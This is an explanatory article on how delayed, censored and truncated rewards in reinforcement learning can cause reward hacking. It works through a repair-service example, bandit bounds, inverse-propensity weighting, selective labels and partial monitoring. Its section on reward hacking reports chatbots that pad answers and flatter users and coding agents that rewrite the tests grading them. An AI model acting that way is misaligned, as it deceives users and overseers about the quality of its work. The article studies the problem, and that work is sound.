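# Delayed, Censored and Truncated Feedback in Reinforcement Learning and Its Effect on Reward Hacking

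## What a learner is shown and what it is meant to achieve

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and changes its behaviour to make higher scores more likely. Researchers have used the method to control robots and to build programs that beat the best human Go players. AI companies use it to teach large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, to solve mathematical problems and write software.

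Feedback in practice is often delayed, censored or truncated, although textbooks mostly assume that each score arrives promptly and in full. A hotel takes the money when a guest books and finds out about the cancellation a week later. A repair firm never hears from the customer who gave up and went elsewhere. A simulation stops after a thousand steps, regardless of what would have happened next. Each of these problems can make a course of action look better in the training data than it was in the world, and an algorithm that learns from such data can come to favour actions whose harms never appear in that data.

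### Agents, policies and returns

Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out the standard vocabulary. The agent is the program that learns, and the environment is everything it acts on. At each step the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state and gives a reward, which is a single number. A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which the agent chooses an action in each state. An episode is one run from start to finish, and the return is the sum of its rewards. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, so an action should get credit or blame for its later effects as well as its immediate reward.

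Many systems give later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The return is then r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it comes after 15 steps and 0.84 if it comes after 17. With γ at 0, only the immediate reward matters. Murphy also interprets discounting as an assumption that the interaction has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at every step.

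The simplest learning problem is the bandit, which has no changing state. The learner repeatedly chooses among the same options, called arms, and each choice gives a random reward. The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A workshop that meets the same fault every morning and has two ways of fixing it faces a two-armed bandit. The usual measure of failure is regret, the reward lost compared with always choosing the best arm. If the best arm gives an average reward of 0.6 and the learner spends 100 rounds on one that averages 0.5, its regret is 10.

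Policy gradient methods are the most common way to train neural networks in reinforcement learning. The network's parameters set the probability of each action. The algorithm runs the policy, records the actions taken and the return that followed, and adjusts the parameters to make each action more probable in proportion to that return. Because returns vary widely between runs, practitioners first subtract a baseline, the expected reward, so that actions that did better than expected become more likely and those that did worse become less likely. Subtracting the baseline makes the updates much less erratic but leaves their average direction unchanged, since the probabilities of all actions must still sum to one. Often a second network, the critic, learns to predict the return and supplies the baseline. The critic learns from the same rewards as the policy, so if those rewards omit a harm,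 the baseline omits it too and the update cannot correct for it.

### Reward hacking

The reward in a training run is a proxy reward, which a person wrote down or another model learned. The true reward reflects everything the designers care about, whether or not the learner ever receives it. Reward hacking is raising the proxy reward in a way that lowers the true reward. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagined an office-cleaning robot that closes its eyes because it earns reward for seeing no mess. They traced one form of reward hacking to partly observed goals, which arise because designers have no perfect measure of the outcome and reward the part they can measure.

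Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea its first formal definition. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of policy π under one reward function and J₂(π) for its expected return under another. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

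A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if some change of policy raises the expected return under one and lowers it under the other. If no such change exists, they are unhackable, and increasing the expected proxy return can never reduce the expected true return.

A proxy reward that covers only part of a job can be hackable even if it is correct about that part. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot cleaning a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is truly worth 1. In one case, the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, no plan scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If the proxy omits the bedroom too, cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen scores 0, although their true values are 1 and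 2. Omission is safe here, roughly, only while the omitted rooms are worth no more in total than any single room the proxy includes.

Even the harmless omission can cause harm once the robot acts at random, as policies in reinforcement learning generally do. Suppose the proxy again omits only the kitchen. A policy that cleans only the attic, on six days out of ten, averages 0.6 on both the proxy and the true reward. A policy that always cleans only the kitchen averages 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

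This is an instance of the paper's main theorem, which applies to any set of policies that has volume, meaning that it contains every small variation on at least one of its members. On such a set, two reward functions can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same value. This is because a policy's expected return is a weighted sum, over all state-action pairs, of the reward for each pair times the (discounted) number of times the policy visits it. If each policy is represented as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, each reward function has one direction of steepest increase, the same everywhere. Unless the two directions coincide, some step increases the return on one reward function and decreases it on the other, and a set with volume contains two policies that differ by such a step. The theorem still applies when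 we consider only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy, since the set of those policies also has volume.

A reward that never reaches the learner acts like a term missing from the reward function, so the theorem gives reason to doubt that incomplete feedback is harmless by default. It does not support a stronger conclusion. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict, because a proxy counts as hackable if it misranks even one pair of policies, including a pair that training would never come near. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) similarly objects that hackability leaves open whether the trained policy does good or harm. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a test based on the result of optimization instead, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. They consider only proxies that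 correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and call such a proxy hackable if the policy that maximizes it has a lower true return than the reference policy. This is closer to what an engineer worries about, but it requires a trustworthy reference policy.

Reward hacking remains common in current systems. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys examples ranging from chatbots that pad their answers and flatter users to coding agents that rewrite the tests used to grade them. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), an audit of five suites of test tasks for AI agents, found that confirmed violations generally became more frequent with each model release before OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Some of that rise may reflect differences in opportunity, because the audited runs varied in whether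 a model could access the internet or a project's version history.

### Delayed, censored and truncated feedback

Delayed feedback is a reward that arrives some time after the action that earned it. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes it from delays in observing the state and in carrying out the action. Late rewards create a credit assignment problem, because the learner has to work out which of its past actions earned each reward. *Choice-Model-Assisted Q-learning for Delayed-Feedback Revenue Management* (2026) studies bookings that bring in revenue immediately but may be cancelled or changed, which shows up between 1 and 14 days later. It therefore separates the cash that arrives on a given day from the reward for that day's decision, since an algorithm that confused the two would attribute cancellations of earlier bookings to today's prices.

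Feedback is censored when the reward for some actions or outcomes exists but never reaches the learner. Amodei and colleagues described an early version, semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent receives its reward on only a small fraction of steps or episodes while its performance still depends on all of them. Censoring is also the extreme case of delay. *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions* (Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues, 2021) allows a delay to be infinite, in which case the reward never appears. In practice, delayed and censored feedback are hard for a learner to distinguish, because a system that updates on Friday cannot tell whether a complaint will arrive on Monday or never.

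Truncation is the cutting off of an episode by a limit on time or length before the task has ended. Termination is the end of an episode because the task is over. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), the paper on a widely used software library for training environments, explains why an algorithm has to distinguish the two. No rewards follow termination, so the value of the future is zero. After truncation, the agent could have kept collecting rewards, so the algorithm should estimate their value. The paper's example is a car race over a fixed number of laps. If crossing the finish line counts as termination, the best policy may be one that would crash just beyond it, because the crash would fall outside the task. If crossing the line counts as truncation, the algorithm trains the car to drive as though the race continued, which is safer but makes the last lap somewhat slower.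 The right choice depends on whether the true reward includes what happens to the car after the race.

Three other difficulties resemble these but are different problems. With a sparse reward, nearly every step earns zero, as in a maze that gives a reward only at the exit. The learner may wander for a long time before it finds a reward, but the zeros are accurate. With a noisy reward, each number is a random draw around the correct mean, and averaging over enough draws removes the error. With hidden state, the agent can't observe everything relevant to its decision. For example, a robot's camera may cover only what is in front of it. The robot may act badly because it lacks information, but its reward can still reflect every consequence of what it did. Amodei and colleagues noted that most reinforcement learning assumes the agent receives its full reward even when it observes only part of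 the world.

### When the gap depends on the outcome

Lost or late feedback may do little harm beyond slowing learning. Whether it does more depends mainly on whether the delay or absence of a reward is related to how good the outcome was.

Lancewicki and colleagues make this distinction for bandits. In their reward-independent setting, the delay can vary by arm but does not depend on that round's reward. The rewards that have arrived from an arm are then a fair sample of all its rewards, and the learner only has to wait for more. In the reward-dependent setting, the delay and the reward are linked. In online advertising, for example, a click registers at once, but the absence of a click is certain only when the visitor leaves the page or enough time has passed, so the earliest data contain too many clicks. The same problem arises in clinical trials, because some side effects take longer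 than others to appear.

With outcome-dependent feedback, the average of the rewards received so far can differ from the average of all the rewards generated. An arm looks worse than it is if rewards of 0 arrive faster than rewards of 1, and better if they arrive more slowly. The error can also be upward for one arm and downward for another, so that the best arm shows a lower average than an inferior one while a sizeable share of the feedback is outstanding. Statisticians make a similar distinction between data that are missing for reasons unrelated to their value and data that are missing partly because of it.

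### The repair example

For example, suppose a repair service can respond to each fault with a quick fix or a careful one. A quick fix earns +1 immediately, but 30% of quick fixes cause a later failure, which subtracts 4 from the reward. A quick fix's true mean reward is therefore 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2. A careful fix takes longer but never causes a failure and always earns 0.6. With complete feedback, the careful fix is clearly better, by 0.8 in expected reward per fault.

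Now suppose that only a fraction p of the failure costs is ever charged to the repair that caused them. The quick fix appears to earn

1 − p × 0.3 × 4 = 1 − 1.2p,

and this exceeds 0.6 whenever p is below one third.

| Share of failure costs charged (p) | Apparent mean of quick fix | Mean of careful fix | Option that looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.2 | 0.6 | careful |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | careful |
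| 1/3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | neither |
| 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.6 | quick |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | quick |

The quick fix looks better than it is at every p below 1, but the learner picks the right option until about two thirds of the costs have gone missing. Feedback can therefore be biased without causing reward hacking. The tipping point is p = 1/3, which is the quick fix's head start (1 − 0.6 = 0.4) divided by its expected later cost (1.2). The learner would be easier to mislead if the head start were bigger or the expected cost were smaller.

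Each of the three feedback structures can lower p. Under delay, p is the share of failure costs that have arrived when the algorithm updates, so it rises if the algorithm waits. Under censoring, it is the share of failures that anyone ever reports. Under truncation, it is the share that happen before the cut-off. If failures fall evenly over the 90 days after a repair and the episode closes at day 30, p is one third and the two options score the same. If the episode closes earlier, the quick fix scores higher.

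Losing data does not bias the estimate if the loss is unrelated to the outcome. A computer fault might wipe half of all job records at random, including both the initial payment and any failure cost. If the learner leaves the wiped jobs out of its averages, 30% of the remaining quick fixes still failed, so their mean is still −0.2. The service needs about twice as many jobs to reach the same confidence, but it reaches the right conclusion. When only the failure costs disappear, more data does not help. At p = 0.25, a million jobs yield a very precise estimate of 0.7 for an option whose real value is −0.2.

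That error changes the behaviour of a policy-gradient learner. If the learner starts with equal probabilities for the two fixes and is never penalised for failures, the baseline is 0.8. The quick fix scores 0.2 above it and the careful fix 0.2 below, so each update moves probability towards the quick fix. If x is the share of jobs that get the quick fix, the average proxy reward is 0.6 + 0.4x and the average true reward is 0.6 − 0.8x. As x rises from 0.5 to 1, the average proxy reward rises from 0.8 to 1.0 while the average true reward falls from 0.2 to −0.2. If every failure were penalised, the baseline would start at 0.2, the quick fix would score 0.4 below it, and updates would move probability towards the careful fix.

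With only two options, a proxy that ranks the policies at all must either match the true order or reverse it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which corrects a gap in one of the theorems of Skalse and colleagues, proves that when the visit counts of all available policies lie on a single line, any two reward functions are hackable unless they rank the policies identically or one of them ranks all the policies equally. The visit counts of the quick fix, the careful fix and every random mixture of them lie on such a line. Above one third, the charged rewards put all the mixtures in the correct order. At exactly one third they rank all the mixtures equally, and below it they reverse the order, so the policy with the highest proxy reward has the lowest true reward.

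## Rewards that are shown only for some actions

In the repair example so far, the training data have mostly included the job but not the penalty for a failure. Often the whole record is missing. A customer whose machine breaks down again may throw away the feedback form, and then the job never enters the training data.

How much this matters depends on why rewards are missing, and statisticians distinguish three cases. Rewards are missing completely at random if their absence has nothing to do with the job. They are missing at random (a confusing name) if their absence depends only on what the learner has recorded, such as the action or the type of machine. They are missing not at random if their absence depends on the reward itself, even among jobs that look identical on record.

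### Absence unrelated to the outcome

The computer fault wiped repair records at random, so those rewards are missing completely at random. The average of the remaining rewards is still unbiased, but it is less precise.

This holds only if the learner leaves the missing rewards out of its averages. Some logs record a zero for each missing reward, which multiplies each action's mean by the share of its rewards that arrived. An action with a true mean of 0.8 and half its rewards missing then averages 0.4, and ranks below an action with a mean of 0.5 and no missing rewards. *Stochastic bandits with arm-dependent delays* (Manegueu, Vernade and colleagues, 2020) points out the extreme case for bandits with late rewards, where an arm whose reward is always 1 but never arrives produces the same data as an arm whose reward is always 0.

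### Absence that depends on recorded circumstances

Suppose half of all faults occur on new machines and half on old ones. Quick fixes never fail on new machines and fail 60% of the time on old ones, so the overall failure rate is 30%, as before. The mean reward of a quick fix is then 1 on new machines and 1 − 0.6 × 4 = −1.4 on old ones. Because new machines are under warranty, the service receives the outcomes of 90% of those jobs, but only 10% of the jobs on old machines. New machines therefore account for 90% of the observed rewards for quick fixes, and the average observed reward is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1.4) = 0.76. This makes the quick fix look better than the careful one, which averages 0.6.

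Inverse-propensity weighting corrects the error by counting each observed reward in inverse proportion to its chance of being seen. For job i, let xᵢ be the recorded circumstances and rᵢ the reward, and let oᵢ be 1 if the learner sees the reward and 0 if it does not. The propensity e(xᵢ) is the probability that oᵢ is 1. Over n jobs that received the same action, the estimate of the mean reward is

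(1/n) × Σ oᵢrᵢ / e(xᵢ).

Out of 1,000 quick fixes, the service sees 450 rewards of 1 from new machines. Each has a weight of 1/0.9, so together they contribute 500. The service also sees 50 rewards from old machines. These sum to −70 and each has a weight of 10, so together they contribute −700. The estimate is (500 − 700)/1,000 = −0.2, which is correct.

The estimate is unbiased. A job with circumstances x and reward r contributes r/e(x) with probability e(x) and 0 otherwise, so its expected contribution is e(x) × r/e(x) = r. Averaging these expected contributions over all jobs gives the mean reward.

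That step relies on two assumptions. Among jobs with the same recorded circumstances, the chance of seeing a reward must not depend on how large the reward is. Every kind of job must also have some chance of having its reward seen, which statisticians call positivity or overlap. If the service never hears about old machines, it has no observations to weight up, and its data cannot show that quick fixes fail on them. Very small propensities are also a problem, because the estimate then relies on very few observations. In the example, 50 jobs represent 500, but if the service heard about only 1% of old machines, five jobs would have to represent all 500.

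The service could also average the rewards for new and old machines separately, then combine the two averages according to each group's share of all jobs. Under the same assumptions, this gives −0.2 too. Weighting is most useful when the learner's choices determine which rewards are observed. In a bandit, only the chosen arm's reward is observed, so the propensity is the policy's probability of choosing that arm, which the designers know exactly. They can also guarantee positivity by keeping every arm's probability above zero.

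### Absence that depends on the outcome

Now suppose that only records of failed fixes disappear, and that a fraction p of them survive. A successful quick fix earns 1 and a failed one earns 1 − 4 = −3, so the average over the surviving records is

(0.7 × 1 − 0.3p × 3) / (0.7 + 0.3p).

If no failures remain in the data, the quick fix appears to earn 1. It looks better than the careful fix until p reaches 0.28/1.08, or about 0.26. The threshold was one third when only the failure penalties were missing, because a failure without its penalty stayed in the data as an apparent success, which distorts the average slightly more than removing the failure does.

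Weighting would work here if the service knew p, since it could count each recorded failure 1/p times. But it can't estimate p from its records. If 1,000 quick fixes leave 700 records, all of them successes, the missing 300 could be any mix of successes and failures. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) make the same point about sequential decisions in *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data*. They explain that no one can tell from the observed data alone whether absence depends on the outcome, so this has to be judged from knowledge of how the data arose.

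Missing rewards can bias estimates in either direction. People tend to rate films they enjoyed, which makes the films look better than they are. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (Wei, Qu and Miao, 2026) describes the opposite pattern in digital marketing. Valuable purchases go unrecorded because the customer clicks on a phone and buys on a computer, while non-purchases are easy to record.

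Wang and colleagues studied how missing data affects off-policy evaluation, which estimates how well one policy would do from data collected under another. They proved that a standard estimator that omits the missing cases remains consistent if whether a case is missing depends only on recorded history, but can be biased otherwise. In a simulation with 1,000 trajectories, the estimator's average error was −0.03 when dropout depended on earlier, recorded rewards and −0.61 when it depended on the reward about to arrive. In the second case, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in 90% of runs with 500 trajectories but only 82% with 1,000, because the additional data narrowed the intervals around a biased estimate.

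A biased estimate does not always lead to a bad choice. Wang and colleagues also took 4,490 complete records of patients with sepsis and deleted parts of them using a rule that depended on the outcome. The estimated values of four treatment policies fell by 0.57 to 0.72, but their ranking did not change. In the repair example, the bias does lead to a bad choice, because nearly all the missing harm comes from one option.

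#### Worst-case bounds

Without further assumptions, the most a learner can get is an interval. The mean reward splits into a part that it sees and a part that it does not:

mean = (share seen) × (mean of seen rewards) + (share missing) × (mean of missing rewards).

Only the last factor is unknown, and it must lie between the smallest and the largest possible reward. Substituting those two values gives a lower and an upper bound, and the gap between them is the range of possible rewards times the share of rewards that is missing. In *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026) derive the bounds by linear programming and show that they are sharp, meaning that no narrower interval is valid on the same data without another assumption. The economist Charles Manski, who developed the approach, stresses in *Coping with Inductive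 Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) that this sort of uncertainty remains even when the sample grows without limit.

Suppose the service knows that a quick fix earns between −3 and 1. If every failed record is missing, the service sees rewards for only 70% of quick fixes, and those average 1. The lower bound on the average reward for all quick fixes is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−3) = −0.2, and the upper bound is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 1. The careful fix averages 0.6, which lies between these bounds, so the service can't tell from the data which fix is better. A pessimistic learner assumes every unobserved reward is the worst possible, so it ranks the options by their lower bounds and correctly chooses the careful fix.

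| Share of failed records that survive (p) | Average of surviving records | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −0.2 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | −0.2 | 0.76 |
| 0.3 | 0.54 | −0.2 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | −0.2 | 0.40 |
| 1 | −0.20 | −0.2 | −0.20 |

The lower bound equals the true mean in every row because the missing rewards were the worst possible. The upper bound is 1 − 1.2p, which drops below 0.6 once p exceeds one third. Beyond that point, the bounds alone prove that the careful fix is better. When p is between 0.26 and one third, the plain average gives the right ranking, but the service had no way to confirm it.

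A pessimistic learner can also choose badly. If no quick fix ever failed and 30% of the records were lost in a computer fault, the bounds for the quick fix would still be −0.2 and 1, and the learner would choose the careful fix and lose 0.4 per job. The method also needs reasonably complete records for the better option. If the records of more than about 22% of careful fixes were missing too, and the service could not rule out that those fixes had earned −3, their lower bound would fall below −0.2 and the learner would switch to the quick fix. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) recounts that the statistician William Cochran tried such bounds for surveys in 1953 and dropped them as too conservative. That objection is stronger for a survey, which aims for an accurate number, than for a choice between actions, where a wide interval is enough if it lies wholly above or below the alternative.

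#### Narrowing the bounds

Other evidence about the missing outcomes can narrow the interval, sometimes to a single point. Wei and colleagues use whatever state the environment enters next. Suppose each machine has a gauge that the service can read after every job, and that it reads low after 90% of failed fixes and 10% of successful ones. The method assigns a number to each reading so that the expected number equals the reward. Writing N for a normal reading and W for a low one,

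0.9N + 0.1W = 1 and 0.1N + 0.9W = −3,

which gives N = 1.5 and W = −3.5. The gauge reads low after 34% of all quick fixes, so the mean reward is 0.66 × 1.5 − 0.34 × 3.5 = −0.2, however many failed records are missing.

The result holds only if the gauge is informative about the reward and has no separate influence on whether a record survives, as it would if customers complained because they saw a low reading. With more possible rewards, the readings must vary enough to distinguish them. Wei and colleagues also require every reward to have some chance of being seen. If all the failed records disappear, the service has no way to learn how the gauge behaves after a failure, so it can't calculate the mean exactly. The gauge still narrows the interval. The surviving records show that successful fixes give a normal reading 90% of the time, but only 10% of the missing jobs gave one, so at most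 one in nine of the missing jobs can have been a success. That lowers the upper bound from 1 to about −0.07, which is enough to show that the careful fix is better.

Chen and colleagues relax the requirement that the extra evidence separate the outcomes well. They used language models to produce measurements from customer-service conversations, such as a predicted satisfaction score, which could be inaccurate or consistently wrong. The method still requires that the customer's actual rating account for any link between the measurement and whether the customer left a rating. In tests on real conversations with artificially missing ratings, the intervals became about 89% narrower.

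### Apple tasting

So far the missing records were fixed in the data. A learner that acts repeatedly can also choose what to observe, but observing may mean risking a mistake. The simplest model of this is apple tasting, which Helmbold and colleagues introduced in 2000. Apples arrive one at a time, and the learner either tastes or discards each one. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one both count as mistakes, but only tasting reveals whether the apple was good. The same problem arises in spam filtering, because users rarely check the messages a filter removes.

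Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, restate the original guarantee. Take a deterministic learner that would taste at most M₊ rotten apples and discard at most M₋ good ones if it saw the truth every time. Helmbold and colleagues showed how to convert it into a randomised learner that sees only what it tastes and makes at most

M₊ + 2√(TM₋)

mistakes in expectation over T apples. The idea is to taste some of the apples that the original learner would discard, each with a small probability η. This wastes at most ηT tastings. It also catches a fraction η of the good apples that the learner would have thrown away, so about 1/η of them pass for each error that it gets to correct, or M₋/η in total. Setting η to √(M₋/T) makes the two costs equal. With 10,000 apples and both M₊ and M₋ at 4, the learner tastes one in fifty of its rejects and makes at most 404 mistakes, against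 8 with full feedback.

The number of extra mistakes caused by missing feedback depends on which action reveals the truth. Suppose there are infinitely many kinds of apple and exactly one is rotten. A learner can taste every apple until it finds the rotten kind, making only one mistake. If exactly one kind is good, a learner with full feedback can still make only one mistake, but under apple tasting the number grows in proportion to √T over T rounds, because discarding is nearly always correct but yields no information. Raman and colleagues proved that, without noise, the worst-case number of mistakes under apple tasting always either stays constant or grows in proportion to √T or T. With full feedback, √T growth does not occur.

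Their algorithm for noisy labels uses inverse-propensity weighting. It tastes every apple with at least a small fixed probability and divides each observed loss by the probability that it tasted that apple. Its regret is at most 3√(LT ln T), where L is the number of mistakes an adversary could force on the best deterministic learner with full, noiseless feedback. No algorithm can guarantee regret below √(LT/8). The minimum tasting probability is needed because a learner that wrongly decided some kind of apple was rotten might otherwise never taste it again.

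Letting the learner choose the order of the apples helps in some cases. Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026), in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, give the example of a company that decides which applicants to interview next. They found four possible growth patterns in the noiseless case, including a new one in which mistakes grow without limit but no faster than the logarithm of the number of items. By their criteria, though, the learner still makes about √T mistakes on the problem with a single good kind, and with noisy labels no learnable problem has a better rate than that.

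In apple tasting, a learner that overrates a kind of apple will taste it and discover its mistake, whereas a service in the repair example that overrates the quick fix will choose it more often and still not see its failures.

### Selective labels

Often a person's earlier decisions determine which outcomes are observed. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju and colleagues, uses bail as an example. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases that defendant. Because judges choose whom to release, the released defendants are not a random sample of everyone charged.

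For example, suppose 100 people face the same serious charge. A judge releases 20 who seem to have strong family support, which the file does not mention, and 2 of them fail to return. An algorithm that uses only the file would estimate a 10% risk for this charge. If it then recommends releasing all 100, and half of the other 80 fail to return, the actual rate is 42%. The estimate was too low because it was based only on people the judge had selected using information the algorithm lacked.

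Inverse-propensity weighting is hard to justify here. The judge acted on unrecorded information, so whether an outcome is missing may depend on the outcome itself, even after adjusting for everything in the file. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only bounds in that case. It derives exact estimates only if the records capture all the relevant information and every kind of case has a real chance of release. The second condition often fails too. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that if experts all agree that a certain kind of person belongs in the group whose outcomes stay hidden, no such person appears in the labelled data.

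Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method called contraction, which uses differences in how lenient judges are. If courts assign cases to judges at random, each judge sees a similar mix of defendants. Suppose the most lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 defendants. To evaluate an algorithm at a release rate of 70%, the researcher removes the 20 of those 90 whom the algorithm rates as riskiest and counts the failures among the remaining 70, whose outcomes are all on record. The researcher can compare the resulting failure rate with that of judges who released 70%. The method cannot evaluate any policy more lenient than the most lenient judge.

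Medicine has the same problem, called "verification bias". Doctors order a definitive test mainly for patients they suspect of having a disease, so accuracy figures based on tested patients can be wrong for everyone else. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the study of this bias back to 1983 and examines it in the prediction of heart disease from electrocardiograms. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the general difficulty that an AI system's evaluation data come from the decision process the system is supposed to improve.

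### Partial monitoring

Partial monitoring is a general theory of learning when the feedback may differ from the reward. Bartók, Foster and colleagues (2013), in *Partial monitoring*, describe each problem by two tables, which the learner knows in advance. For every combination of action and outcome, one table gives the loss and the other gives the signal, which is all the learner sees after acting. If there are finitely many actions and outcomes, every problem belongs to one of four classes, according to how fast regret must grow in the worst case.

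| Class | Situation | Regret after T rounds | Rough size at T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | One action is best whatever happens | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | Actions in contention for best reveal which of them is better | √T | 1,000 |
| Hard | Finding out requires an action that is not in contention | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Hopeless | No combination of actions reveals which is better | T | 1,000,000 |

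The figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors. Bartók and colleagues left a gap for certain problems with an adversarial environment. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) closed that gap.

Their example is a spam filter that can answer "spam", "not spam" or "don't know". A wrong answer has a loss of 1, "don't know" has a loss of c, and the filter learns the true label only when it answers "don't know". If c is 0, the problem is trivial because the filter can always give that answer. If c is above 0 but no more than 1/2, the problem is easy, because "don't know" is at least as good as guessing when the two kinds of message are equally common. If c is above 1/2, "don't know" is never the best answer, and the problem is hard. The exponent 2/3 comes from a trade-off in the hard case. Answering "don't know" m times adds regret proportional to m and leaves an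 error of about 1/√m in each later decision, so total regret over T rounds is roughly m + T/√m, which is smallest when m is around T^(2/3). Apple tasting is easy, as *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) notes, because tasting is one of the two actions that could be best.

The condition that separates hopeless problems from the rest is global observability. For any two actions a and b, there must be numbers v(c, s), one for each action c and signal s, such that for every outcome j

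Σ v(c, signal of c under j) = loss of a under j − loss of b under j,

where the sum runs over all actions c. The signals then contain enough information to calculate which action is better, even if they never show either loss directly. Lattimore and Szepesvári turn this into an estimate by choosing each action c with some positive probability and dividing v(c, s) by that probability, which is inverse-propensity weighting once more. A problem is easy if the calculation for each pair of directly competing actions needs only those two and any others that are also optimal wherever the two tie.

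If the repair service never learns about failures, no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than the number of jobs. The service sees the same data whether no quick fixes fail or 30% do, so any algorithm chooses the quick fix for the same expected share x of jobs in both cases. It loses 0.4(1 − x) per job if none fail, because the quick fix is then better, and 0.8x per job if 30% fail. The best compromise is x = 1/3, which loses about 0.27 per job in either case.

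Masking only some outcomes can be enough to prevent a learner from telling which action is better. Bartók and colleagues give a problem with two actions and six outcomes. The learner can identify the first four outcomes but cannot tell the fifth from the sixth. Action 1's loss is 5 lower than action 2's under the first outcome, 3 higher under the fifth and 5 higher under the sixth. Suppose the first outcome occurs 45% of the time and one of the two masked outcomes occurs the rest of the time. Action 1 is better by an average of 0.6 per round if the masked outcome is always the fifth, but action 2 is better by 0.5 if it is always the sixth.

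If the service can make a follow-up call to the customer after a quick fix without losing any reward, the repair problem becomes easy. If each call reduces the reward by 0.1, the problem is hard, because a quick fix with a call always earns less than one without. An optimistic algorithm, which picks whatever action could still turn out best, would therefore never make the call. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) also describes this failure for problems with changing states. The rates for easy and hard problems apply to the worst case, which is a failure rate close to 10%, where the two fixes earn the same. At a failure rate of 30%, relatively few calls would show which fix earns more.

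Even in a hopeless problem, some policies are better than others. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring* (2019) mentions an alternative definition of regret that compares the learner with an objective it can actually achieve. If the repair service gets no reports of failures, it can guarantee at most 0.6 per job, by always choosing the careful fix.

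## Rewards that arrive late

Until a late reward arrives, it is missing from the data just as a censored one is, but the learner can wait for it. Waiting hurts performance because the learner has to keep acting in the meantime, and how much it hurts depends on whether good and bad outcomes take equally long to report.

Late rewards do less damage than late observations or actions. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* proves that the longer an agent waits to observe the state or carry out its actions, the lower the best return it can achieve. A late reward leaves the best policy and its return unchanged, so the agent loses only the reward it misses while learning that policy.

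### Delays unrelated to the outcome

In *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) worked out how much delay harms performance in a broad class of problems that includes bandits. They distinguish stochastic problems, in which each arm's rewards are independent draws from a fixed distribution, from adversarial ones, in which rewards can change arbitrarily from round to round.

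For stochastic problems, they wrap an ordinary bandit algorithm in a program that keeps a queue of returned rewards for each arm. When the algorithm asks for an arm, the program supplies the next reward from that arm's queue. If the queue is empty, the program plays the arm until a reward arrives. The expected regret is at most

(regret without delay) + Σ ΔᵢGᵢ,

where Δᵢ is the gap between the mean rewards of the best arm and arm i, and Gᵢ is the expected peak number of arm i's rewards that are outstanding at once. If every report in the repair example comes 100 jobs late, at most 100 quick fixes are outstanding at any time. The delay then costs at most 0.8 × 100 = 80 in total, whether the service handles a thousand jobs or a million.

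The proof requires delays that are independent of outcomes. The queue can then hold rewards in the wrong order, because independent draws remain a fair sample when something unrelated to their values shuffles them. But if failures take longer to report than successes, the front of the queue contains too many successes.

Delay increases regret more in adversarial problems, because an old reward may be of little use in the current round. For a fixed delay of d rounds, one method runs d + 1 copies of an algorithm in turn, so that each copy gets its feedback before its next move. If one copy has regret of at most c√n over n rounds, the total over T rounds is at most c√((d + 1)T), so a delay of 99 rounds makes the bound ten times as large as it would be with no delay. According to *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025), the optimal regret for adversarial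 bandits with K arms is of order √(TK) + √D, where D is the sum of all the delays. With a fixed delay, D equals dT, so the regret due to delay keeps growing with T.

#### Why the choice of algorithm matters

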